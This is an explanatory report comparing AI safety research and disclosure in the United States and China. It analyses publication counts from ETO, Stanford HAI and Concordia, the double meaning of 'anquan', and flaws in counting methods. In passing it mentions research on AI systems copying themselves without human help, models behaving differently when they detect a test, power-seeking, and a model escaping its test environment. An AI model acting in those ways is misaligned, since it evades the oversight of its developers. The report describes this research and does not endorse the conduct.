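# Comparing AI Safety Culture and Research Openness Between Countries: Methods and Evidence

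## What a comparison between countries has to measure

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse (for example, to break into computer networks or design a pathogen) or because a system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. A comparison between countries has to measure whether developers in one country put more into that effort than developers in another, and whether they tell outsiders more about it. The United States and China get most of the attention because they have most of the frontier developers, the organisations that train general-purpose models near the current limit of capability. To compare countries, researchers count papers, grade company documents, read legal filings, test models, collect accident reports and listen to staff. None of these methods directly measures how much a developer cares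 about safety, and two of them can rank the same two countries in opposite orders.

### The dispute

In American policy debate, the comparison usually comes up when someone proposes a safety rule or a slower pace and someone else objects that Chinese companies disregard safety and would use the time to take the lead. The show notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, call this the "but China" argument and claim that it ends about half of all AI policy arguments in the US. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing such a race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

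The objection came back in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed that companies pace their work so that safeguards could keep up. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states the objection in its title. President Trump's version was that "whoever wins AI wins", as reported in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Amodei shares part of the worry. According to Kumari, he wants democracies to keep their lead over China and accepts that the size of the lead limits how far they can slow down.

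Against this, Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, an op-ed for Time magazine, rejects the premise and says that it gives cover for a race to the bottom. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, so he has a stake in the answer. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues from Tsinghua University that Chinese and American experts still talk seriously about AI risks, whatever the headlines suggest. The Cognitive Revolution notes lean the same way but concede that Chinese models currently have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast, and the host does not name the people he met in China.)

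Governments will act on some answer to this question, whether or not it is a good one. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that without information about the other side's tests and guardrails, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival has sacrificed safety for speed. The suspicion is mutual. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which read Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development.

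The futility argument also has a gap. Even if Chinese developers are careless, American restraint would be futile only if it also made the US lose its lead, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%. (A full pause would have a far larger effect, but most people who discuss one want it to be mutual.) And if Chinese developers are careful, that doesn't mean Beijing would agree to slow down. A diplomat seeking an agreement needs to know whether the Chinese government would hold its companies to it, whereas someone worried about an accident needs to know what happens inside the companies, and good evidence on one question may be of very little use for the other.

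### Research, disclosure, practice and debate

People on both sides tend to argue from whatever evidence is easiest to find, such as a set of papers, a company policy or a president's speech. It helps to distinguish four subjects.

Published safety research is the most visible thing to compare. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that much of the Chinese technical work on frontier safety came from leading universities and relatively little from leading AI companies, in contrast with the US. A country can therefore produce a lot of safety research while its AI developers publish very little of it. Research openness is the extent to which a developer publishes its methods and results, including safety findings that reflect badly on it.

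Disclosure is information that a developer releases, to the public or to a regulator, about a model, its tests or its risk management. The most important public documents are system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Several organisations grade companies on these public documents, but outsiders cannot grade a filing that only a regulator reads.

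When most people ask who takes safety seriously, they are probably thinking of practice inside organisations, such as whether managers delay a launch when testers find a problem, and whether the testers had time to look for one.

Finally, public debate is what scientists, officials and journalists say. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings from prominent Chinese researchers. Many come from speeches in Chinese to audiences in China, which is a fair reply to the charge that such warnings are meant to impress foreigners. But the warnings are poor evidence of what engineers at Alibaba do before a release. The same statement can also support opposite conclusions. For example, the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranks the problem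 as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to happen soon.

The China AI Safety and Development Association shows how easy it is to confuse these subjects. Its leaders launched it in February 2025 and present it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous capabilities. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself, although several of its member institutions do. They think the government backs it chiefly to have a part in global discussions, while some of the experts involved appear genuinely worried about catastrophe. A count of national safety institutes would therefore put China level with Britain, although the association would have no entries in a list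 of the models those institutes had tested.

### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The group returned to the term in 1988, then devoted a report to it, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), because readers had asked how to tell whether a plant had one. Rule-breaking alone did not explain the accident. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a consultancy's retrospective, relays the finding that the operators put the reactor into a condition that virtually guaranteed an accident without violating a number of vital operating policies, because nobody had articulated any.

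The 1991 report defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. It also calls for an operator's safety policy to put safety above production targets and project schedules when they conflict. Applied to AI, safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with speed or profit. *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, notes that there is still no universal definition; one alternative is "the way we do things around here".

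Values and habits are invisible, so the nuclear experts looked for tangible signs of them. For example, an operator might have an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, or enough experienced staff to work without undue haste. The experts expected everyone in the industry to answer, "But this is what we do already", so they added an appendix of detailed questions, intended for self-examination rather than as a checklist.

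Official policy can be a poor guide to people's habits. Schein (2014), in a draft for an IAEA meeting, describes a hospital where persuasion programmes and rules had failed to get doctors to wash their hands often enough. When groups of doctors were finally asked why, they cited inconvenience and lost time, and the hospital installed hand-washing stations throughout. An outsider who had read only the hospital's policy would not have learned that doctors were failing to wash their hands, or why.

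An inspector in a nuclear plant can watch people work and question them. Outsiders who study an AI company mostly have the documents it chose to release, the behaviour of its products, and the occasional account from a former employee. They therefore have to infer its safety culture from indirect evidence, and a claim about a whole country's safety culture requires a further inference. The 1991 report describes "national climates", which governments help to create through law and well-staffed regulators, but safety culture itself is a characteristic of organisations and the people in them.

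### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs similar observability on both sides, a sensible denominator and the same concept.

Observability is how much outsiders can see of what an organisation does. If an American company publishes an account of a model that escaped its test environment, and a Chinese company reports a similar event only to its regulator, a tally of public reports will show one incident in the US and none in China.

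A count of safety papers needs a denominator, such as the total number of papers a laboratory publishes. Ten safety papers a year are half the output of a laboratory that publishes twenty papers, but only 0.5% of the output of one that publishes two thousand. Averages over companies can also mislead. According to Cognitive Revolution's notes, OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average on safeguards so much that most of the reported gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear without them. A comparison should also account for capability, because a developer whose model cannot write a working cyberattack has less to test and report than one whose model can.

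A "safety assessment" under a Chinese regulation and a "safety evaluation" in an American system card may examine quite different dangers, even though both use the word "safety."

### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". As Sheehan explained in 2024, it can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of models, or control of politically sensitive content. Some analysts therefore write "safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does.

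The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which can distort a count of AI safety documents. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required providers to complete *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan writes that the purpose of these evaluations was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. A researcher who searches Chinese documents for the word and labels every result "AI safety" will include them. A search of English documents for "AI safety" will miss much comparable work, because English speakers classify it as content moderation or cybersecurity. English labels also change over time. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

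China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses the ambiguity of "AI safety" to dispute the idea that Chinese and Western views of it are converging. It examines a Chinese standard for generative AI that lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and one set of sample questions treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. The article also reports a test in which three Chinese chatbots were asked to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave a stock reply that named no programmes, while Alibaba's named some, along with government initiatives. The stock reply counts as safe by the logic of those sample questions, but a foreign tester checking for political bias would mark it as a failure. The same answer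 could therefore raise or lower China's safety score.

The word *anquan* (safety or security) does not always refer to censorship, though. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and it addressed generated content in a separate section. Sheehan takes *anquan* here to mean large-scale threats to the public. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) find growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which an influential Chinese standards body released in September 2025. Meanwhile, the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites a study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in Chinese standards for generative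 AI. These trends are compatible, since a single standard can list loss of control and banned political content under the same heading. A careful researcher will therefore classify documents by the hazards they describe rather than by the word in their titles.

Translations need the same care. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* that official English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in important ways. For example, the official English text of the 2024 decision uses the phrase "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Sheehan's more direct translation uses "supervision and regulation system".

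### The developers and their surroundings

A national AI ecosystem includes more than its companies. Universities, regulators, independent testers, the press and civil society all affect how developers behave and how much outsiders find out.

The leading American developers are companies that mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them through an app or an online connection but cannot examine the trained parameters. Meta's Llama models were the best-known exception. The US also has privately funded non-profit safety organisations, which Cognitive Revolution's notes describe as the source of nearly the whole Western safety field. In China, academics do the equivalent work.

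Many Chinese developers are private as well. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company better known for online shopping. Many of these developers release open weights, so anyone can download a model's trained parameters, though not necessarily its data, methods or safety tests. They are also closely regulated. Sheehan describes mandatory registration and testing, and according to the podcast's notes, companies are in contact with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, every week and sometimes every day. By the same account, the rules apply to the services businesses offer to the public rather than to the underlying models. State-affiliated institutions work alongside the companies. In 2024, Sheehan counted one of them, Shanghai AI Lab, among the country's most prolific producers of safety research.

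Other countries have fewer developers, and the evidence about them is thin. France has Mistral, which has released the weights of many of its models. South Korea has LG AI Research and Naver, Canada has Cohere, Israel has AI21 Labs, and the United Arab Emirates has the company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that released the weights of its Falcon models. Bengio and colleagues thank industry reviewers from Cohere, G42, LG AI Research and Naver, which at least suggests some engagement with AI safety. They list none from Mistral, AI21 Labs or any large Chinese developer, although two Tsinghua professors served as senior advisers. The list may depend as much on who was invited as on who was interested.

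A developer's country and ownership do not reliably show how open it is. The Emirati institute belongs to a government and gives its models away, while OpenAI is a private company and mostly does not. Any country can have a state-directed programme, in which the government sets the aims, funding and level of secrecy, and both the American and the Chinese armed forces develop AI that outsiders cannot inspect. Wagner and colleagues advise caution with any source that claims "China does X", because companies, ministries and scientists there want different things. DeepSeek and OpenAI are both private companies, but outsiders can examine the parameters of DeepSeek's models directly and must rely much more on OpenAI's own account of what it built. Comparing them therefore does not set an opaque Chinese state programme against open Western commercial laboratories.

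## What counts of published safety papers show

A publication count is the number of papers on a topic that a database attributes to a country or organisation. Counts are popular in comparisons between countries because the papers are public, and researchers in Beijing and California post preprints on the same websites and submit to the same conferences. But making a count requires several decisions, each of which can change the ratio between two countries.

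### How a count is made

To count the AI safety papers China produced last year, an analyst first needs a corpus, a collection of papers to search. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a merged database of hundreds of millions of academic articles, and for AI safety it counts only those with English titles and abstracts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses a much smaller corpus, the papers accepted at six conferences. Four cover AI in general (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and two specialise in ethics and fairness (AIES and FAccT).

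Anyone counting safety papers needs a rule that separates them from the rest. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the observatory trained a machine-learning model to do this. ETO's definition of safety is very broad and covers security and related concerns. ETO warns that the model sometimes lets in papers that don't belong, and it calls its figures estimates. Stanford HAI's researchers search for keywords instead. Their security keywords, listed in the appendix, include "red teaming" and "adversarial attack", but also "fraud detection" and "cybersecurity". People then check the papers that contain the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checks the titles and abstracts of the others. With keywords, anyone can see why a paper was included, but the search will miss a paper on models that deceive their users if it contains none of the listed words.

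The third step is to assign each paper to a country. Analysts normally go by where the authors work, so a paper that a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford counts for the United States. Multinational companies make this harder. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that Tse runs, listed China's main safety research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The list includes Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company, and a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Concordia left ByteDance off its map of the groups because researchers based in the US had done the relevant work.

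Finally, the analyst has to decide how to count papers whose authors work in different countries. Under full counting, each country gets credit for a whole paper. In Stanford HAI's example, a paper with two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution adds one to each country's total. Under fractional counting, the countries share the credit. If the analyst divides it by author, the US gets two-thirds of that paper and China gets one-third.

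The choice between full and fractional counting matters most for countries that often write papers together. Suppose that of ten papers, four have only American authors, two have only Chinese authors, and four have equal numbers of both. Full counting gives the US eight papers and China six, a ratio of 1.33 to 1, and the two countries' percentages add up to 140%. Fractional counting gives the US six and China four, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Joint papers make countries look more equal under full counting, which is the method ETO uses.

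### The ETO figures

The latest edition of ETO's Research Almanac covers 2019 to 2024. The table lists the five countries with the most AI safety articles, plus Canada and Australia. The last column shows each country's top-cited articles divided by all its safety articles.

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as share of country's own |
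|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 3% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 2% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |

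The US produces about 1.7 safety articles for every Chinese one. The US share of the world total was 30% in the previous edition. In both editions, some articles lack information about where their authors work. Relative to population, Britain, Canada and Australia produce at least as many safety articles as the US, and China produces far fewer.

The six-year totals probably make the current American lead look larger than it is. China's output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by only two-thirds. If each country's output had grown at a steady rate, the US would have published roughly 1,500 articles in 2019 against China's 460, and roughly 2,500 in 2024 against China's 2,100. The American lead would have shrunk from more than three to one to about 1.2 to one. Real growth was less smooth (world output jumped in 2023), so these yearly numbers are only a rough guide.

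India has the highest growth rate in the table, but from a very low base. Its articles have few citations so far, probably in part because most are recent.

### Citations

Citations are the usual way to give important papers more weight than obscure ones. ETO defines top-cited articles as the 10% of safety articles from each publication year with the most citations. About 14% of American safety articles are top-cited, as are about 14% of Chinese ones.

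The average American article nevertheless has 48.1 citations and the average Chinese article 35.5. The age of the papers probably explains some of the difference, since more of China's papers are recent and have had less time to collect citations. The top-cited measure largely avoids this problem because it compares each paper only with others from the same year.

Within the top-cited group, American articles also average more citations than Chinese articles, at 235 compared with 172. Articles in this group account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two national averages. Age may explain some of the difference here too, but ETO's totals don't show how much. An article with authors in both countries counts for both, which brings the two countries' rates closer together.

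The same pattern appears among universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 145 top-cited safety articles, more than any other organisation, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has 126. But Carnegie Mellon's articles average 366 citations, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's.

Some smaller countries do better on this measure than either of the big two. Nearly a fifth of Australia's safety articles are top-cited. Singapore has 165 top-cited articles but isn't among the ten countries with the most safety articles, so it must have fewer than 931 in total and a rate of at least 17%.

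### Concordia's database of Chinese frontier safety papers

Much of the research ETO counts as AI safety has little to do with the dangers people argue about in Washington and Beijing. A paper on making a small image classifier more reliable may meet a broad definition of AI safety, but counting it doesn't show whether anyone is studying loss of control of the most capable systems.

Concordia's database is much narrower. It contains only papers and preprints that study frontier models, chiefly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research, and to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It excludes autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, but includes work on misuse and on attacks that trick a model into misbehaving. Concordia acknowledges that the restriction to frontier models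 excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, and says it accepted this to have a clearly defined dataset.

*The State of AI Safety in China* reports an average of nearly 15 such papers a month over the six months before its publication in May 2024, up from six a month over the preceding seven months. ETO's count for China averages 94 a month over its six years. Most of the difference must come from the definition of safety, since ETO's average includes years when Chinese researchers published much less. A writer can therefore make Chinese safety research look large or small by choosing which database to cite, even if they quote it accurately.

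The most common topic in Concordia's 2024 data was alignment, which it defines as controlling the propensities of AI systems and making their actions beneficial to society. Several groups worked on "unlearning", a way to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A laboratory at Tianjin University published a test for power-seeking and self-awareness in language models, and Shanghai AI Lab published one with more than 200 questions on subjects such as chemical and biological harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Western safety researchers also study these subjects. Another Shanghai AI Lab test also checks models for Chinese values such as harmony, so even a narrow definition of safety doesn't fully separate it from conformity with local norms.

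Papers on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, were scarce. Concordia says this is partly because much interpretability research uses models too small to qualify for its database. The figures alone therefore don't show that Chinese researchers neglected the subject.

Concordia identified the key research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior researchers who guided it. A group qualified if at least one of its members had that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups did. Most are in universities, including several at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and most are in Beijing or Shanghai. Few are in companies, which fits Sheehan's observation from the same year that Chinese companies published relatively little frontier safety research.

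Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026, along with a website for exploring the database. According to Cognitive Revolution's notes, the database shows 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month by mid-2026, up more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. But Concordia gave a figure of six a month for most of 2023 in its 2024 report, which would make the increase eight- to tenfold. If the mid-2026 figure is right, output has roughly quadrupled since early 2024. That figure is a podcaster's reading of the database, so it deserves less confidence than the earlier ones.

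The notes also describe the recent papers as close counterparts of Western work. One Chinese paper reports that AI systems can copy themselves without human help, and another examines whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Interpretability work has also become more common, and examples include two papers from March 2026. *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, mentions further Chinese papers on self-replication and safer protein models.

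Concordia doesn't count American papers, so its database can't show which country publishes more safety research. The podcast's host guesses that researchers in the US and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month. China would match them at the low end of that range and publish several times fewer papers at the high end. Finding out would require applying Concordia's inclusion rule to American papers, which seems feasible and would be more useful than another broad count.

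### Conference papers and the 2025 reversal

Stanford HAI counts papers on what it calls responsible AI, a wider category than AI safety. Of the 1,521 such papers that the six conferences accepted in 2025, it classes 641 as security and safety, 462 as fairness and bias, 405 as transparency and explainability, and 248 as privacy and data governance, with some papers in more than one group. Its country figures combine all four subjects, so a country could score well through work on, for example, discrimination in hiring software while publishing nothing about dangerous capabilities.

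In 2024 the US led with 788 papers and China had 322. In 2025 China led with 812, and the US had 394. Singapore came third with 112, followed by the United Kingdom with 103 and Hong Kong, which the index lists separately from China, with 98. European output fell in both years.

This is the only count in which China is ahead of the US. The finding would be important if it held up, but there are reasons to doubt it. American researchers would have had to halve their output in a year when the total across all countries grew by 19%, and it's hard to think of anything at American universities and companies that would cause such a drop. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. But China already had that lead in 2024, when it was far behind in responsible AI, so the lead can't explain the timing of the reversal.

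A change in how the index assigns papers to countries might explain part of it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 669 American and 268 Chinese papers for 2024. The 2026 edition raised those figures to 788 and 322, but both editions give a total of 1,278 papers for that year. The set of papers therefore seems to have stayed the same while their assignment to countries changed. If the method or the data on authors' employers changed again for the 2025 papers, the two years are not strictly comparable. This is only a suspicion, and another year of data should help to settle it.

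The US has the largest total in both Stanford's data for 2019 to 2025 and ETO's data for 2019 to 2024. Both datasets also show rapid growth in China's output, as do Concordia's monthly figures. China may now match or exceed the US in annual output, but these data are too weak to establish that.

### Safety as a share of AI research

China publishes more AI research of every kind than it used to, so some growth in its safety papers was to be expected. Comparing a country's share of the world's safety papers with its share of all AI papers is a fairer test of its priorities.

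China's share of AI safety articles is smaller than its share of AI publications overall. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, measured publication shares using fractional counting and OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly papers. China's share of AI publications rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the US and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. In ETO's data, China's share of safety articles is 12%.

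The two percentages are not directly comparable, because ETO covers earlier years, counts joint papers in full and leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The choice of method can change the result greatly. Stanford HAI, which also used OpenAlex, puts China's share of AI publications in 2024 at 17.8%, about half of Hung's figure for the following year. Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of the papers, and excluding those would raise China's share to about 29%.

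If missing information about authors affects two countries about equally, it should distort the ratio between them less than it distorts each country's share. The US has about 0.4 AI publications for every Chinese one in Stanford's data for 2024, and 1.7 safety publications for every Chinese one in ETO's data. Safety therefore appears to make up a considerably larger part of American AI research than of Chinese AI research. The best support for this comes from ETO's previous edition, which made the comparison within a single database, with the same restriction to English titles and abstracts. Authors at Chinese institutions were less prevalent in safety research than in AI research overall or in other AI subfields.

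A small fraction doesn't show that Chinese researchers care less about safety, because it can still be a lot of work when the total is very large. The absolute number of papers matters more for judging how much safety knowledge a country produces, while the fraction is more relevant to how its researchers divide their attention.

Among influential papers, the American lead is also clearer in safety than in AI as a whole. Hung finds that China has recently had the largest share of high-impact AI publications, but warns that citations measure influence, not quality. Stanford HAI counts 46 publications with American authors and 41 with Chinese authors among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, compared with 64 and 33 for 2021. In ETO's list of top-cited safety articles, American institutions have a 30% share and Chinese institutions 16%.

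Safety is a minor subject in both the US and China. ETO estimated that it made up about 2% of AI research worldwide between 2018 and 2023, and described it as a small fraction of AI research in each country. Stanford HAI reported that responsible AI as a whole, which includes security and safety, made up around 8% of the papers accepted at each of the four general conferences in 2025. Security and safety papers were about 42% of the responsible-AI papers across all six conferences. If the same proportion holds at the general ones, security and safety would make up between 3% and 4% of their accepted papers.

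## Why publication counts are weak evidence

ETO has published its count of AI safety papers three times. The US share of the world total fell from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the third, while China's stayed at 12%. Part of the apparent US decline over those few years comes from changes in ETO's data. Other counts have similar weaknesses, though these don't all favour the same country.

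### Three editions of one count

The first edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, covers articles from 2017 to 2022. The table compares it with the two later editions. Numbers marked ≈ are calculated from ETO's figures.

| Period | Articles worldwide | US share | US articles | China's share | Chinese articles | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
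| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | ≈12,000 | 12% | ≈3,600 | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | ≈13,500 | 12% | ≈5,400 | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | ≈56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 | 30% | 16% |

Each edition covers six years, five of which are also in the next edition. The third edition dropped 2018 and added 2024. If nothing else had changed, the American total could fall only if American researchers published fewer safety papers in 2024 than in 2018. The total fell by about 1,700, but the US probably published only 1,200 to 1,700 safety papers in 2018 (40% of a world output of roughly 3,000 to 4,200, estimated from the growth rates in the first two editions). American researchers would therefore have had to publish almost nothing in 2024, yet ETO reports that their output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Rounding could account for only a few hundred papers of the fall.

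ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision of the Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind the count. ETO built its own system for matching authors' stated affiliations to organisations and countries. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, and ETO warned that some counts had fallen as a result. ETO also stopped using Web of Science, a commercial index, which removed about 7% of the corpus's publications. The corpus's *Documentation* dates the revision to October 2025, and its change log lists no change to the classifier that identifies safety papers. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 edition uses the new affiliations.

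ETO hasn't published the old and new counts side by side, but readers can estimate the revision's effect on each country from the third edition's growth rates, 66% for the US and 365% for China. Running these backwards at a steady pace to 2017 gives about 9,700 American articles for 2017–2022, compared with 12,000 in the first edition, and about 3,700 Chinese articles, compared with 3,600. The revision seems to have cut the American count by around a fifth and left the Chinese count almost unchanged. ETO found that losing Web of Science affected regions fairly evenly, so the corrected affiliations are the more likely cause of the difference.

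In the first edition's figures, the US published 3.3 safety papers for every Chinese one in 2017–2022. The estimate from the newer data for the same period is about 2.6, and the ratio for 2019–2024 is 1.7. The American lead shrank, but a little under half of the apparent drop from 3.3 to 1.7 came from the revision of the 2017–2022 figure.

The ranking of organisations changed too. In the second edition, Tsinghua was the only institution outside the US among the ten that published the most safety papers. In the third, the Chinese Academy of Sciences was third with 494 papers, and the Technical University of Munich was ninth. One new year of data is unlikely to explain the academy's whole rise. Its researchers work in many institutes and write their affiliation in different ways, so its total depends heavily on how well a database matches those names to one organisation.

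### How the definition changes the result

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, and much research on how people and AI systems interact. It excludes most work on privacy and public policy, as well as indirect effects, such as whether large-scale use of AI might destabilise governments. Prominent topics in the first edition included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

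Concordia's definition covers only frontier models and gives a much lower count for China in the same year. Its averages imply about 72 Chinese papers between April and December 2023, or eight a month. ETO's figures imply about 130 a month for 2023, roughly sixteen times as many. Both numbers are approximate, because ETO's assumes steady growth and one of Concordia's averages spans the new year. Concordia's stricter rule on authorship accounts for some of the gap. The trends also differ. Concordia's monthly average more than doubled from the first half of its dataset to the second, while ETO's Chinese count grew by about 36% a year.

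Even a single organisation can change its criteria between counts. Concordia listed 13 key Chinese safety groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, although it found that more groups had become interested in AI safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* attributes the drop to a much higher bar for inclusion. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little, merged two and added four.

A definition of safety broad enough to include bias probably favours the US, because American researchers publish much more on bias than Chinese researchers do. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias, of which 389 had an American author, 79 a British one and 60 a Chinese one. That is 6.5 American papers for every Chinese one. ETO doesn't say how many of its safety papers concern bias. If a quarter of the American ones did, and its bias papers had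 the same 6.5 ratio, removing them would cut the ratio of American to Chinese safety papers from 1.7 to about 1.4.

Even within bias research, a country's share of authorship depends on the topic. China's share was 1.5% for general fairness methods but 19.1% for bias in language models. Shrestha and colleagues infer that Chinese researchers lean towards technical and generative AI. Someone could therefore make China look negligent by counting papers on general fairness methods, or diligent by counting papers on bias in language models.

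ETO's classifier also makes mistakes. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and other Georgetown researchers relabelled 256 of them. The two groups agreed on only 75% of those, although both had read the same definition. The classifier trained on the labelled articles has a precision of 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it marks as safety research are something else. Its recall is 79.8%, so it misses about a fifth of the safety articles.

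These errors partly cancel out in the total. If there were 1,000 real safety articles, the classifier would find about 800 of them and add nearly 300 wrong ones, for a total of about 1,090. If the error rates were the same everywhere, they would change every country's count by the same proportion. But ETO reports no accuracy figures by country, so a difference large enough to shift the comparison could go undetected. For example, if precision were 80% for American articles and 65% for Chinese ones, the American lead in correctly labelled articles would be 2.1 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1. Swapping the two precision figures would reduce the lead to 1.4 to 1.

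The classifier may also be biased against newer work. ETO launched the Almanac in May 2023, and most of the rules it used to train the classifier are based on particular words, publication venues or dates. If ETO hasn't retrained it since, the classifier may miss papers that use the newer vocabulary of language-model safety. This would undercount China more than the US, because a larger share of China's safety papers is recent.

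### Papers in Chinese and papers from nowhere

ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac says the Almanac is restricted to English because ETO has lost access to many Chinese journals, a loss it attributes to Chinese policy. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, but an article published only in one of them is now missing, even if it has an English abstract.

This favours the US, but nobody has measured by how much. To match the US count for 2019–2024, Chinese researchers would need about 5,000 more safety articles in sources that ETO doesn't cover, or three-quarters as many as it already counts for them. That seems a lot if safety means research on frontier models, where ambitious authors usually want an international audience. It's more plausible if the definition includes the reliability of industrial software. The same rule also undercounts work from other countries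 whose researchers publish in their own language. Japanese is the most common language for titles in the corpus after English.

Many papers in the count are not assigned to any country, and must lack information about where their authors work. The ten countries with the most safety articles have about 31,800 of the 56,000 between them. That sum counts some joint papers more than once, so at least 24,000 articles are not credited to any of the ten. Japan, in tenth place, has 931, so it would take another 26 countries as productive as Japan to account for the rest.

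If a quarter of all articles had no country listed, the American share of the rest would be 28% and the Chinese share 16%. The ratio between them would stay the same as long as the missing data affected both countries equally. But a fall in a country's share of the world total, such as the American fall from 40%, may partly reflect an increase in articles with no country listed.

The number of papers with missing affiliations can also change when a database updates its software. OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources, released a new version in November 2025, and users soon noticed that fewer articles had affiliations. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) examined over 13 million articles from large commercial publishers. Jahn's post announcing the analysis, *Decrease in affiliation metadata*, reported that only around 6% of 2025 articles from Elsevier, the largest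 publisher, still had affiliations. Jahn suspects that publishers supplied too little information, though the move to the new version also seems to have caused technical faults.

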